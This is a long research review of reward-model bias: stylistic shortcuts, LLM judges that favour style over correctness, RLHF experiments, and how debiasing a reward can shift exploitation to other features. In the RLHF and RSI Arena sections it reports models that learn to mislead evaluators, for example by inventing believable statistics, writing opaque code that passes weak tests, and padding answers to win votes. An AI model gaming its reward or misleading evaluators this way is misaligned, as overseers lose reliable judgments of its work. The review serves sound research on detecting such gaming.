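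Ma and colleagues trained two simple classifiers to separate preferred from rejected answers. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", which reveal little about an answer's content. The other used the number of tokens, number of sentences, average sentence length, variety of vocabulary and density of punctuation. The classifiers were right 61–65% of the time on users left out of the training data.

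The paper treats this as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, since neither classifier exceeded 65%. But guessing would give 50%, so style carries some information about which answer is preferred. The large Skywork reward model scored 67–72% on the benchmark, not far above the classifiers. This does not mean it used the same cues, because the classifiers were trained on the benchmark's own answers and the reward model was not.

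To test the reward models directly, Ma and colleagues had another language model paraphrase every answer. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, which suggests these models depended little on exact phrasing. However, for three of the six, the accuracy reported before paraphrasing differs from the paper's main results by five to seven points. Paraphrasing may also leave an answer's length and number of sentences much the same.

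### Who decides that a feature is superficial?

A statistical test can show that a feature raises the reward, but not that it shouldn't. In the Safety part of RewardBench 2, refusing may be what makes an answer to a dangerous request better. An apology is then a sign that the model correctly refused, though a model could also learn to apologize without refusing. Ravuru and Srivastava make a similar point about film reviews, where words like "terrible" predict a negative label because they express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect.

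Quantified uncertainty is just as hard to classify. In He and colleagues' example, the user had said that accuracy varied by about two points between runs, so an answer that gave this range would be more informative. The rewritten answer gives a confidence of 80–90%, which has no such basis. Whether the feature is superficial depends on whether the numbers are right, and the feature's description doesn't specify that.

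Edits meant to change only an answer's presentation can also affect its substance. In another of He and colleagues' tests, the question was why cattle can fly, and the feature was answering directly before giving context. The original answer contradicted itself, saying that cattle have wings or the ability to fly but are not naturally capable of flight. The edit put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the beginning, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The new opening is more direct, but it also makes the answer's conclusion clearer, so the gain does not come from presentation alone.

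Wang and colleagues let Claude decide first and then check its choices by hand. They expect the choice of judge to matter little, because readers can see from their examples that the features are undesirable. That argument is convincing for triple spaces, but the method can only find features on which the judge and the reward model disagree. If both favor jargon, the search discards jargon before a person sees it. The human labels in RewardExplainer have the same limitation, since a feature that misleads both people and the reward model will rarely produce a disagreement.

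### Why a search can come back empty

Wang and colleagues found no candidates in 13 of their 20 topics, but the reward model may still have biases there. Even a well-known preference can be limited to certain prompts. In their tests, the reward model strongly favored lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of prompts, so a search that used only the mixture could have missed this preference.

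To estimate how much the proposal step misses, the researchers planted biases in a reward model's scores. They gave answers a bonus for opening with a word like "Sure", or for containing headings or lists, and added random noise to hide the bonus. The language model often proposed the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It did worse when almost none or almost all of the sampled answers had the feature. Each condition had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain.

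This test probably makes the search look better than it is. Openers, headings and lists are familiar features, so a language model might suggest them whatever the scores were, but an unfamiliar feature would be harder to guess. The search's success under heavy noise also suggests guessing, because the scores then contained little information about the planted bias.

A search can also miss a feature because its proposals cannot express it. UNMASK tested 95 patterns on the part of RewardBench 2 about following precise instructions, and none passed. Ravuru and Srivastava say they cannot tell whether that part has no surface cues or only cues that their patterns cannot express. A line of code cannot reliably recognize a condescending tone, for example. Triple spaces are easy to express in code, but none of the answers that Wang and colleagues sampled contained them, and a search that started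 from a different sample might never have tried them.

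## Checking preference gains against answers known to be right or wrong

A search that relies on a judge to recognize bad features will miss any feature that also misleads the judge. Researchers can avoid this problem by using questions with known answers. They can then check whether a rise in preference comes with a rise in an independent measure, such as the share of answers that are correct, programs that pass their tests, or dangerous requests that are refused.

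If only the preference score rises, the gain may still be real. Suppose evaluators read 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong, and approve the ones they believe are right.

| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Total approved | Evaluators' mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 35 | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| After training, if explanations become clearer | 45 | 20 | 65 | 25 |
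| After training, if wrong answers become more convincing | 35 | 30 | 65 | 45 |

Approval can rise by 10 points while correctness stays at 50%, either because clearer explanations help evaluators recognize right answers or because more convincing errors lead them to approve wrong ones. To tell these cases apart, researchers need the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that evaluators approve.

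### Planting errors in answers

The simplest test checks, without any training, whether evaluators notice errors at all. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the factual errors and the quality of the English. They checked the answers by hand and edited those that lacked the intended flaws. The evaluators were 377 crowd workers, 20 "experts" (people with a master's degree from an English-speaking country but no specialism in the topics), GPT-4 and Claude-1. The table gives chess-style ratings for some of the answer types.

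| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Correct, 100 words, grammatical errors | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| About three minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| About three major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

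GPT-4 rated the long answer with minor errors 110 points above the short correct one, enough to win about 65% of comparisons. It also rated answers with major factual errors above answers with bad grammar. Errors hardly affected the crowd workers' ratings, and they even preferred the long answer with major errors to the short correct one. The experts rated the short correct answer about the same as the long one with minor errors and well above the one with major errors.

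GPT-4 could detect many of the errors it tolerated. When Wu and Aji asked it about accuracy alone, it rated the short correct answer at 1158 and the long one with minor errors at 993, reversing the order. Asking the crowd workers about accuracy did not help much, since they rated short correct answers at 963 and short answers with major errors at 955.

A reader could reasonably prefer a longer answer with a minor error, typically an invented name, if it gave twice as much advice. The crowd's tolerance of major errors is harder to defend, since these included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The expert ratings are also less certain, because the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

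*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyzed 2023 data from 1,396 people, who gave factual and informative answers an average importance of 88.7 out of 100. But their ratings of answers were associated at least as strongly with length, formatting and refusal language as with text features meant to capture what they said they valued. Those text features are only rough stand-ins, so this does not prove that people ignored errors they had noticed.

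Current judges are much better at detecting errors than those of 2023, but they still miss some. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-6 caught 79.6% of the made-up answers in the HaluEval test and accepted 97.1% of the correct ones. The paper's own judge, JEV, was about as good at catching made-up answers, but its accuracy on another benchmark fell from 85.4% to 76.6% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

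### Style, correctness and the judge's overall verdict

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied how LLM judges combine several criteria. They told the judges to compare answers to the 500 questions in the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, as well as overall. Across the tested models, the correlation between the style score and the overall score averaged 0.999 over four judges, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness.

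The near-perfect correlation with style does not prove that style determined the verdict, because the same judge gave both scores. It may have preferred an answer for other reasons and then rated its style to match. The correlation of 0.881 is also not low.

Their experiment with planted flaws is more informative because it changed the answers. They took the highest-scoring model's answers, introduced one kind of flaw throughout, and measured the relative drop in the model's score.

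| Change to every answer | Drop in score |
| --- | --- |
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact reversed or changed | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

The sarcastic answers lost nearly everything, even though they kept their facts. However, the rewriter changed the tone of the whole answer, while the researchers changed only one fact. An answer full of errors would presumably have lost more than 13%. Compression may also have removed useful detail, despite an instruction to keep the factual claims. Still, a 13% drop seems small, since changing one fact, such as "always" to "never", can make an answer useless.

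To compare preference with independent scores, Feuer and colleagues assembled SOS-Bench from 19 existing benchmarks. It has 152,380 items with known answers, covering world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They tested versions of Llama 3 8B before and after DPO training on preference pairs. The names in the table refer to the datasets used for the earlier supervised training.

| Starting model | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
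| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The judge's score at least doubled for two of the three models, while world knowledge fell slightly for all of them. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. Safety improved clearly for the Magpie model, so some of its higher preference score may reflect a real improvement.

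The paper's abstract says that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with the concrete measures, which is too strong. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of benchmarks that have known answers. With so few models, a correlation below about 0.7 could be due to chance, so these figures cannot establish that there is no relationship.

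A flat knowledge score is also weak evidence that DPO improved only style. Training on a modest number of preference pairs is unlikely to teach a model many new facts, but it could teach the model to explain more clearly what it already knows, which a multiple-choice test would not measure.

### Human approval before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people's judgments of a model's output before and after RLHF. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, an average of 34.

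They trained small models from 2023 with PPO. For reading, they used either a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes or a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the few simple tests people wrote when checking code.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had produced an answer. The table gives false-positive rates for questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

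| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness fell by only 1.8 points for the reading model with the general reward, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which discusses the experiment. This is enough to work out which answers gained approval. The approval rate plus the error rate counts every right answer once and every approved wrong answer twice. That sum rose by 9.4 + 7.4 = 16.8 points while right answers fell by 1.8, so approved wrong answers rose by (16.8 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points, as a share of all answers. Approved right answers rose by only 0.1 points, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers,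 as in the last row of the made-up example.

Less effort by the evaluators does not explain this. The readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. Some of what misled them went beyond style. The trained reading model invented more believable evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions, and its wrong programs often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote.

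### A flaw in the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading model had almost no chance to improve. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models saw none of the passage, so a policy that had to guess could gain reward only by arguing better for its guess. In the critics' rerun, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

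Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave the full passage to both the reward model and the policy. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Reward and correctness now rose together, and accuracy went from 49% to 72%. When they again hid the passage from the reward model and cut it short for the policy, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so most of the improvement depended on access to the passage.

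*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the LessWrong version of the critique, includes a reply in which the original team defends the setup as realistic. The team says that common training software truncates long inputs, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to check a long text. But a person with three minutes can still look up a quotation in the passage, which a reward model without the passage can't do.

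Human evaluators still approved more of the wrong answers, but the critique makes the experiment poor evidence about RLHF in which the policy and reward model have the information they need. The critics did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the wrong answers of their 72% model would also have been more convincing. The programming result is less affected, although the experiment cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Wen and colleagues also report that policies trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, not PPO itself.

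### Training on votes in 2026

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares changes in votes with changes in benchmark scores. Ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model, and people compared the assistants in blind votes. Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it.

Across the ten models, human ratings and benchmark results had a correlation of 0.73 after the first round, but the changes in the two measures between rounds had a correlation of −0.19. The table shows four of the models. The human ratings are relative to NVIDIA's assistant and adjusted for length and formatting. On the benchmark scale, 0 is the base model and 100 is NVIDIA's assistant.

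| Training agent | Change in human rating | Change in benchmark progress | Typical answer length, in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +172 | +4 | 61 → 508 |
| Step 5 Preview | +98 | +1 | 326 → 322 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +68 | −18 | Longer |
| GPT-6 Astra | +6 | +11 | 519 → 305 |

The DeepSeek-trained model seems to have won votes partly by writing longer answers. Without the style adjustment, its rating rose by 305 points relative to NVIDIA's assistant, and the adjustment removed about 44% of that gain. Some of the added text was probably needed, though, because many of the model's original answers were extremely short. Length cannot explain the Step-trained model's gain, since its answers stayed about as long as before. That model may have become more useful in ways the benchmarks don't measure, or more appealing in ways the adjustment doesn't cover.

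Some agents deliberately pursued style. One concluded from the votes that length was "the only lever" and changed its training answers and instructions to produce longer responses. Another used a reward model to choose training prompts and model versions. By the agent's own measurement, that reward model predicted votes about as well as length did.

The correlation of −0.19 does not show that better answers fail to win votes, because with only ten models the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.5. The agents also had more time and computing power, so the votes were not the only difference between the rounds. The benchmark average includes some scores from LLM judges. One of these, Arena-Hard, rose by a median of 4 points, while the knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell by 2 and the coding test SciCode fell by 4. This resembles what Feuer and colleagues found after DPO, but the changes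 are small.

Safety has to be measured separately too. The MiniMax-trained model gained votes while its score for helping with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The DeepSeek-trained model gained more votes, and the same score fell from 12.2 to 1.2.

### Rewarding accuracy directly

Training for accuracy can lower preference. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on example answers and then with DPO to make fewer false claims. Factual precision, the share of the model's claims that were correct, rose by 22.8 points, but its win rate against the original model was only 37.8%. Online reinforcement learning that rewarded precision, detail and overall quality improved the first two and gave a win rate of 54.4%. Preference and accuracy rose together in this case, but the model was rewarded for both.

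This result may be hard to reproduce with limited compute. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran the method with much less training, updating only a small set of added weights. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on another set of prompts, about a tenth of the published gains, while the answers became less detailed. Because of the difference in training, the rerun doesn't refute the original result.

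### What a correctness score can miss

Correctness tests leave out much of what people reasonably want, such as clear explanations and a suitable tone. They also usually don't check whether a response followed instructions about how to do the task. *SWE-IF* (2025) added 30 kinds of automatically checkable instructions to programming tests. Across 31 models, a score that combined code correctness and instruction following matched human preferences better than either did alone. A developer who checked only whether the code worked could have dismissed some of those preferences as superficial.

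Correctness scores can also depend on surface features. Most of the MiniMax-trained model's 18-point loss came from answers that no longer ended in the format the scoring program required. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the line beginning "Answer:", compared with 80 before the second round. A person could have read many of those 1,435 answers easily.

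Three results together would therefore be the best evidence that a gain is purely stylistic. First, preference would rise while accuracy, instruction following and safety stayed level on the same kinds of prompts, in tests where the model had room to improve and enough information to do so. Second, approval would rise about as much for wrong answers as for right ones. Third, the gain would disappear when a rewriter gave the old and new answers the same style without changing their content. If the gain survived that rewrite, the new answers would probably be better in some way that the correctness tests had missed.

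## Why a debiased score can still mislead once a model is trained on it

A developer who finds that a reward model favors long answers can correct it, confirm on a benchmark that the bias is gone, and then train a policy on the corrected score. *Reward Bias Substitution*, a May 2026 paper from Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the benchmark result cannot show whether the correction worked. A policy that no longer gains reward by writing more may gain it another way, such as by sounding more certain. The paper calls this reward bias substitution.

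### The test set and the policy's own answers

Researchers estimate a reward model's bias on the audit distribution, which is the fixed set of prompts and answers they test it on, such as the pairs in RM-Bench. But the correction has to work on the policy-induced distribution, which consists of the answers a policy writes after training against that reward model.

To estimate the bias, the paper uses a regression of the reward on a list of features, such as length and confidence. If Φ is the list of an answer's features and r is its reward, the coefficients are

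g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φ r]

where E is the average over the audit distribution. This is ordinary least squares. The coefficient g_i, or linear reliance on feature i, is the number of points the reward rises for one more unit of that feature when the other listed features stay the same. The simplest correction, which the paper calls a projection, subtracts those points:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − g_i · φ_i(x, y)

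where φ_i(x, y) is the amount of feature i in the answer. On the audit distribution, the corrected reward has a coefficient of exactly zero for feature i and the same coefficients as before for all the others. If researchers repeat the regression on those answers, they will always find that the bias has gone, because the subtraction guarantees it.

### How removing a reward for length can raise confidence

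Suppose the two features are length and confidence, each measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. Longer answers tend to contain more caveats, so their correlation is −0.5. The reward model gives 1 point per standard deviation of length and 0.5 points per standard deviation of confidence, and the KL coefficient β is 1.

If the features of the starting policy's answers follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty becomes very simple. Training keeps the spread of the features the same and shifts their averages by

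shift = Σw / β

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and w is the list of reward weights. Each feature moves because of its own weight and also because of the weights on features correlated with it.

| Reward | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, weights 1 and 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | −0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 0 |
| Length weight removed, weights 0 and 0.5 | −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 | 0.5 |

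Under the original reward, answers get longer but not more confident. Rewarding confidence raises it by 0.5, but rewarding length adds caveats that lower it by 0.5. The correction removes the reward for length, so confidence rises by 0.5. A regression on the audit distribution would not reveal this increase, since the coefficient for confidence is 0.5 before and after the correction.

The correction also shrinks the reward's standard deviation across the starting policy's answers from 0.87 to 0.50, and a smaller reward has the same effect as a larger KL penalty. If the developer scaled the corrected reward back up to its old spread, confidence would rise by 0.87 instead of 0.5. Rescaling doesn't change which of two answers scores higher, so a benchmark that only counts correct rankings would give both versions of the reward the same score.

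### Six possible outcomes

The paper compares the policy that the original reward produces with the one that the corrected reward produces, to see whether the true reward (the quality the developer wants) rose or fell and whether any spurious feature other than the target changed. A feature is spurious if the average true reward does not depend on it among answers to the same prompt that match on the other features.

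| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A developer can overcorrect by subtracting too much for a surface feature or by removing useful information that the feature carried. For example, a strong length penalty might make a policy leave out steps the user needs. A weaker correction can solve the problem if the developer only subtracted too much, but it may not be enough if the feature carried real information.

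The right-hand column covers more than its labels suggest, because a move in the other spurious feature counts in either direction. In the paper's simulated examples of contaminated success and harmful substitution, that feature fell by 0.16 standard deviations after the correction, even though the reward model favored it, so the policy was exploiting it less than before. In the harmful case, the true reward fell because quality was correlated with the target feature, not because the policy had found a new way to gain reward.

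The same thing can happen in the worked example. If the reward model gave no points for confidence, the original reward would lower confidence by 0.5, and removing the length weight would bring it back to its starting level. This would also appear as substitution in the table. To show that one exploit has replaced another, researchers also have to check which way the feature moved and compare its level with that of the model before training.

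### Why no score on the test set can separate them

Suppose answers also have a third feature, quality, which is the true reward and earns 1 point per unit from the reward model. The reward model, the correction and the test set stay fixed, and only the starting policy changes. With β = 1, removing the length weight changes average confidence by −ρ and average quality by −κ, where ρ and κ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality, respectively, in the starting policy's answers.

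| ρ | κ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

Any score that depends only on the test set is the same in all four rows, because the test answers, their features and their rewards are the same. This includes ranking accuracy, the correlation between reward and length, and any combination of such measures. Knowing the true quality of every test answer would not help, because the missing information is about the starting policy. The paper's impossibility proof uses four starting policies in a Gaussian example of this kind, and its conclusion covers RewardBench and RM-Bench.

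The choice of test answers can also change the outcome. In another simulation, the reward depended on both the target feature and its square. When the feature's average in the test answers matched its average in the starting policy's answers, the estimated coefficient was 1.0, and the correction lowered the true reward by 0.10. When the test answers averaged 1.5 standard deviations lower, the coefficient was −1.40. Subtracting this negative coefficient increased the reward for the feature, and the true reward rose by 0.14. The reward model and starting policy were the same in both cases.

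The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Real starting policies may be similar enough that a good benchmark score usually predicts a good outcome, though some evidence suggests that it often doesn't. The paper cites an earlier comparison in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy.

The theorem still allows a solution, because developers normally know the starting policy and can sample from it. If the test answers come from that policy, developers can estimate the features of the trained policy's answers without training it. They weight each answer by exp(r/β), normalize the weights across answers to the same prompt, and take the weighted average of each feature. This works only when the optimization is fairly light. Otherwise a few high-scoring answers receive almost all the weight, and the sample may not contain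 the kind of answer that the policy would learn to write.

The mathematics also assumes single replies and training that reaches the exact optimum under a KL penalty. Real training stops earlier, and some developers use no KL penalty. These details change the exact shifts in the example but not the basic concern, since a policy can write answers unlike those in the test set under any training method.

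### Which measurements would be enough

A companion theorem shows that the six outcomes can be told apart by optimizing one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected one, then measuring the true reward and every other spurious feature in both policies' answers. This is enough because these quantities define the outcomes. In practice, nobody has the true reward for open-ended answers or a complete list of spurious features. The researchers accept that passing such a test shows only that no substitution occurred among the features measured.

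The recommended practical test of a debiased score is best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two starting policies from different model families. Researchers should track length, confidence and sycophancy, and report the spread of the rewards before and after the correction. They should also estimate the bias by comparing answers to the same prompt, because adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt can change a regression that pools all prompts but has no effect on training.

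The paper suggests treating a feature as unchanged if its shift is within the margin of error, so small studies are more likely to find no change in other features. With 100 answers from each policy, the margin is roughly 8 percentage points for a trait that appears in about 10% of answers, so a rise in flattery from 6% to 13% could count as no change.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

To test for substitution in real training, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, the algorithm that compares several answers to each prompt, using prompts from the preference dataset UltraFeedback. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with a penalty for length:

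r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · (tokens in y) / 100

They trained four 600-step runs with different random seeds at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8. At λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens lower the score by 8 points, so the 2.52-point bonus for invented details that Wang and colleagues measured in this reward model offsets the penalty for about 32 extra tokens.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
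| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The AUROC is the chance that the model states more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

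Training without the penalty left confidence, AUROC and TriviaQA accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. Confidence also rose above its starting point rather than just returning to it, so the result meets the paper's definition of harmful substitution.

The cause of the damage is less clear. Accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4, so a preference for confident answers may not explain the drop. A small model may recall a fact more reliably if it first writes a sentence or two of context, which the penalty discourages. Repeating the training with a reward model that does not favor confidence would test this. If accuracy fell just as much, the loss would have come from brevity.

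The penalty may also have done more than remove a bias. The researchers chose λ by hand instead of estimating how much the reward model relied on length. In *One Bias After Another*, the same reward model penalized verbose solutions to mathematics problems, so it may have had little preference for long answers. In that case, the penalty mostly added a preference for short ones. The experiment is therefore a good warning about strong length penalties, which developers use, but weaker evidence about a correction that only cancels an existing bias.

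The experiment is also small, with one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. Four seeds per setting are enough to show that a 15-point drop was not a single unlucky run, but other models might behave differently.

Length penalties could also encourage sycophancy. In a separate measurement, eight language models wrote 14,375 replies to Reddit posts by people who, according to other users, had behaved badly. Replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjustment for the model and the post. Disagreeing politely probably takes more words, so a policy trained with a length penalty might disagree less, although this did not clearly happen in the GRPO experiment.

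### Testing published length corrections again

*Reward Bias Substitution* also tests two published corrections on five reward models, using best-of-N selection instead of training. One, a calibration method, fits a smooth curve to estimate the average reward at each length, then subtracts that estimate from the reward. On answers to AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037.

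The correlation between length and score pools answers to all the prompts, but best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose a request for an essay gets long answers with high scores, a yes-or-no question gets short answers with low scores, and the reward model slightly prefers the shorter answers to each prompt. The pooled correlation is positive, so the calibration lowers the scores of long answers, which strengthens the preference for short ones.

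Something similar seems to have happened here. After the calibration, the four strongest reward models all favored shorter answers when comparing responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. On the GSM8K math problems, all five models favored longer answers, and the four strongest showed a larger correlation between score and length than before. The length-controlled win rate of the selected answers fell in two tests and rose in two others. In one GSM8K test, accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

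The other correction, from *One Bias After Another*, removes the direction in the reward model's internal activity that tracks length. It did better, improving results for four of the five reward models. The researchers did not measure confidence or sycophancy in these tests, so the failures could be due to either overcorrection or harmful substitution.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* tested the same calibration method on the FsfairX reward model. Calibration raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons from 49.8% to 80.1% but lowered Easy accuracy from 88.4% to 59.6%. The researchers then used FsfairX, with and without calibration, to label preference data for DPO training of Gemma-2-9b-it. Despite the 30-point gain on Hard comparisons, the model trained on the calibrated labels had a lower AlpacaEval win rate than the one trained on the original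 labels (51.3% compared with 58.6%). It also wrote shorter answers, and its length-controlled win rate was higher (60.6% compared with 55.3%).

The same experiments may show a case of substitution. With a different reward model, GRM, calibration shortened Gemma's answers by 6%, and a simple length penalty shortened them by 22%. But the average number of exclamation marks per answer rose from 0.50 to 0.62 with calibration and to 0.66 with the penalty. This did not happen with FsfairX, and the paper gives no margins of error, so the increase may be due to chance.

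The paper's own method had fewer side effects but changed less. It identifies neurons in the reward model whose activity tracks any of five style features and holds those neurons at their typical values. With GRM, exclamation marks stayed at 0.49, but answers became only 2% shorter. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points in three of four comparisons and fell by 0.3 in the other.

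*Reward Bias Substitution* also surveys 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the new tests of published corrections. Another 12 measured the trained or selected answers and reported an improvement, but did not report enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not measure the true reward on a policy's answers, and none of the 30 measured the policy's confidence. This missing evidence does not show that the corrections failed, and all 12 reported improvements could be genuine.

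### BiasReducer

*BiasReducer* (September 2026) comes closer to the recommended tests than most of this work, although it does not cite the May paper. It corrects a reward model without retraining it. In the five reward models it covers, the last step computes the score as a weighted sum, r = w · h + b, where h is the model's internal representation of the answer. BiasReducer changes only the weights w.

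It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. A small network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, learns to compute one number for each attribute from h. It trains on measured differences between real answers and, for most attributes, on rewrites that add or remove the attribute. An extra number captures changes common to all the rewrites, the same incidental polishing that RATE cancels with a second rewrite.

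For each attribute, BiasReducer then finds the direction C in which h tends to move when the attribute increases, and edits the weights:

w′ = w − λ · (w · C) / (C · C) · C

At λ = 1, the edited reward has no linear relationship with the attribute's value across the source answers. A smaller λ removes part of the relationship, and a larger one reverses it. The method picks the λ that changes the rewards most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than 2 percentage points. For a new set of answers, it ranks the attributes by their apparent influence on the scores and combines up to four edits, without needing preference labels for those answers.

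Across the five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench and from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict. The last gain is the largest and the hardest to interpret, because a model biased towards short answers also scores well on that benchmark. For the small Skywork model, BiasReducer selected λ = 1.5 for length on Arena-StyleConflict, which on its own turns a reward for length into a penalty half as large. The paper doesn't report Easy or Normal accuracy for RM-Bench, so the gain on Hard comparisons may have come with lower accuracy on Easy ones, as it did when Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted their training data.

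The impossibility theorem concerns evidence like benchmark accuracy, but *BiasReducer* also tested one edited reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, on policies. In best-of-256 selection, the edited model chose shorter answers than the original from the same candidates. The average length fell from 265 to 228 words for Qwen3-4B and from 267 to 225 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers chosen by the edited and original models about equal in quality.

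The researchers then trained both policies with GRPO and had Claude judge their answers to 100 new prompts.

| Policy and reward | Quality, 1–10 | Needlessly wordy | Sycophantic | Average words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Trained on the original reward | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Trained on the edited reward | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
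| Trained on the original reward | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Trained on the edited reward | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Both policies were 15 or 16 percentage points less wordy with the edited reward than with the original. With 100 prompts, differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance, at least for these training runs. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker because the difference for Qwen comes from only four answers. Quality did not clearly change for either policy, so the edit seems to have removed some padding without noticeable harm.

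These tests follow several of the May paper's recommendations by measuring answers from optimized policies, using starting models from two families, and tracking both length and sycophancy. But they cover only one of the five reward models, the one whose accuracy had improved most on two of the three benchmarks. The paper describing these tests also does not report how the edits changed the spread of the rewards. This makes it hard to tell whether the edited reward favored different answers or just put weaker optimization pressure on the policies, which would also keep their answers closer to their starting length.

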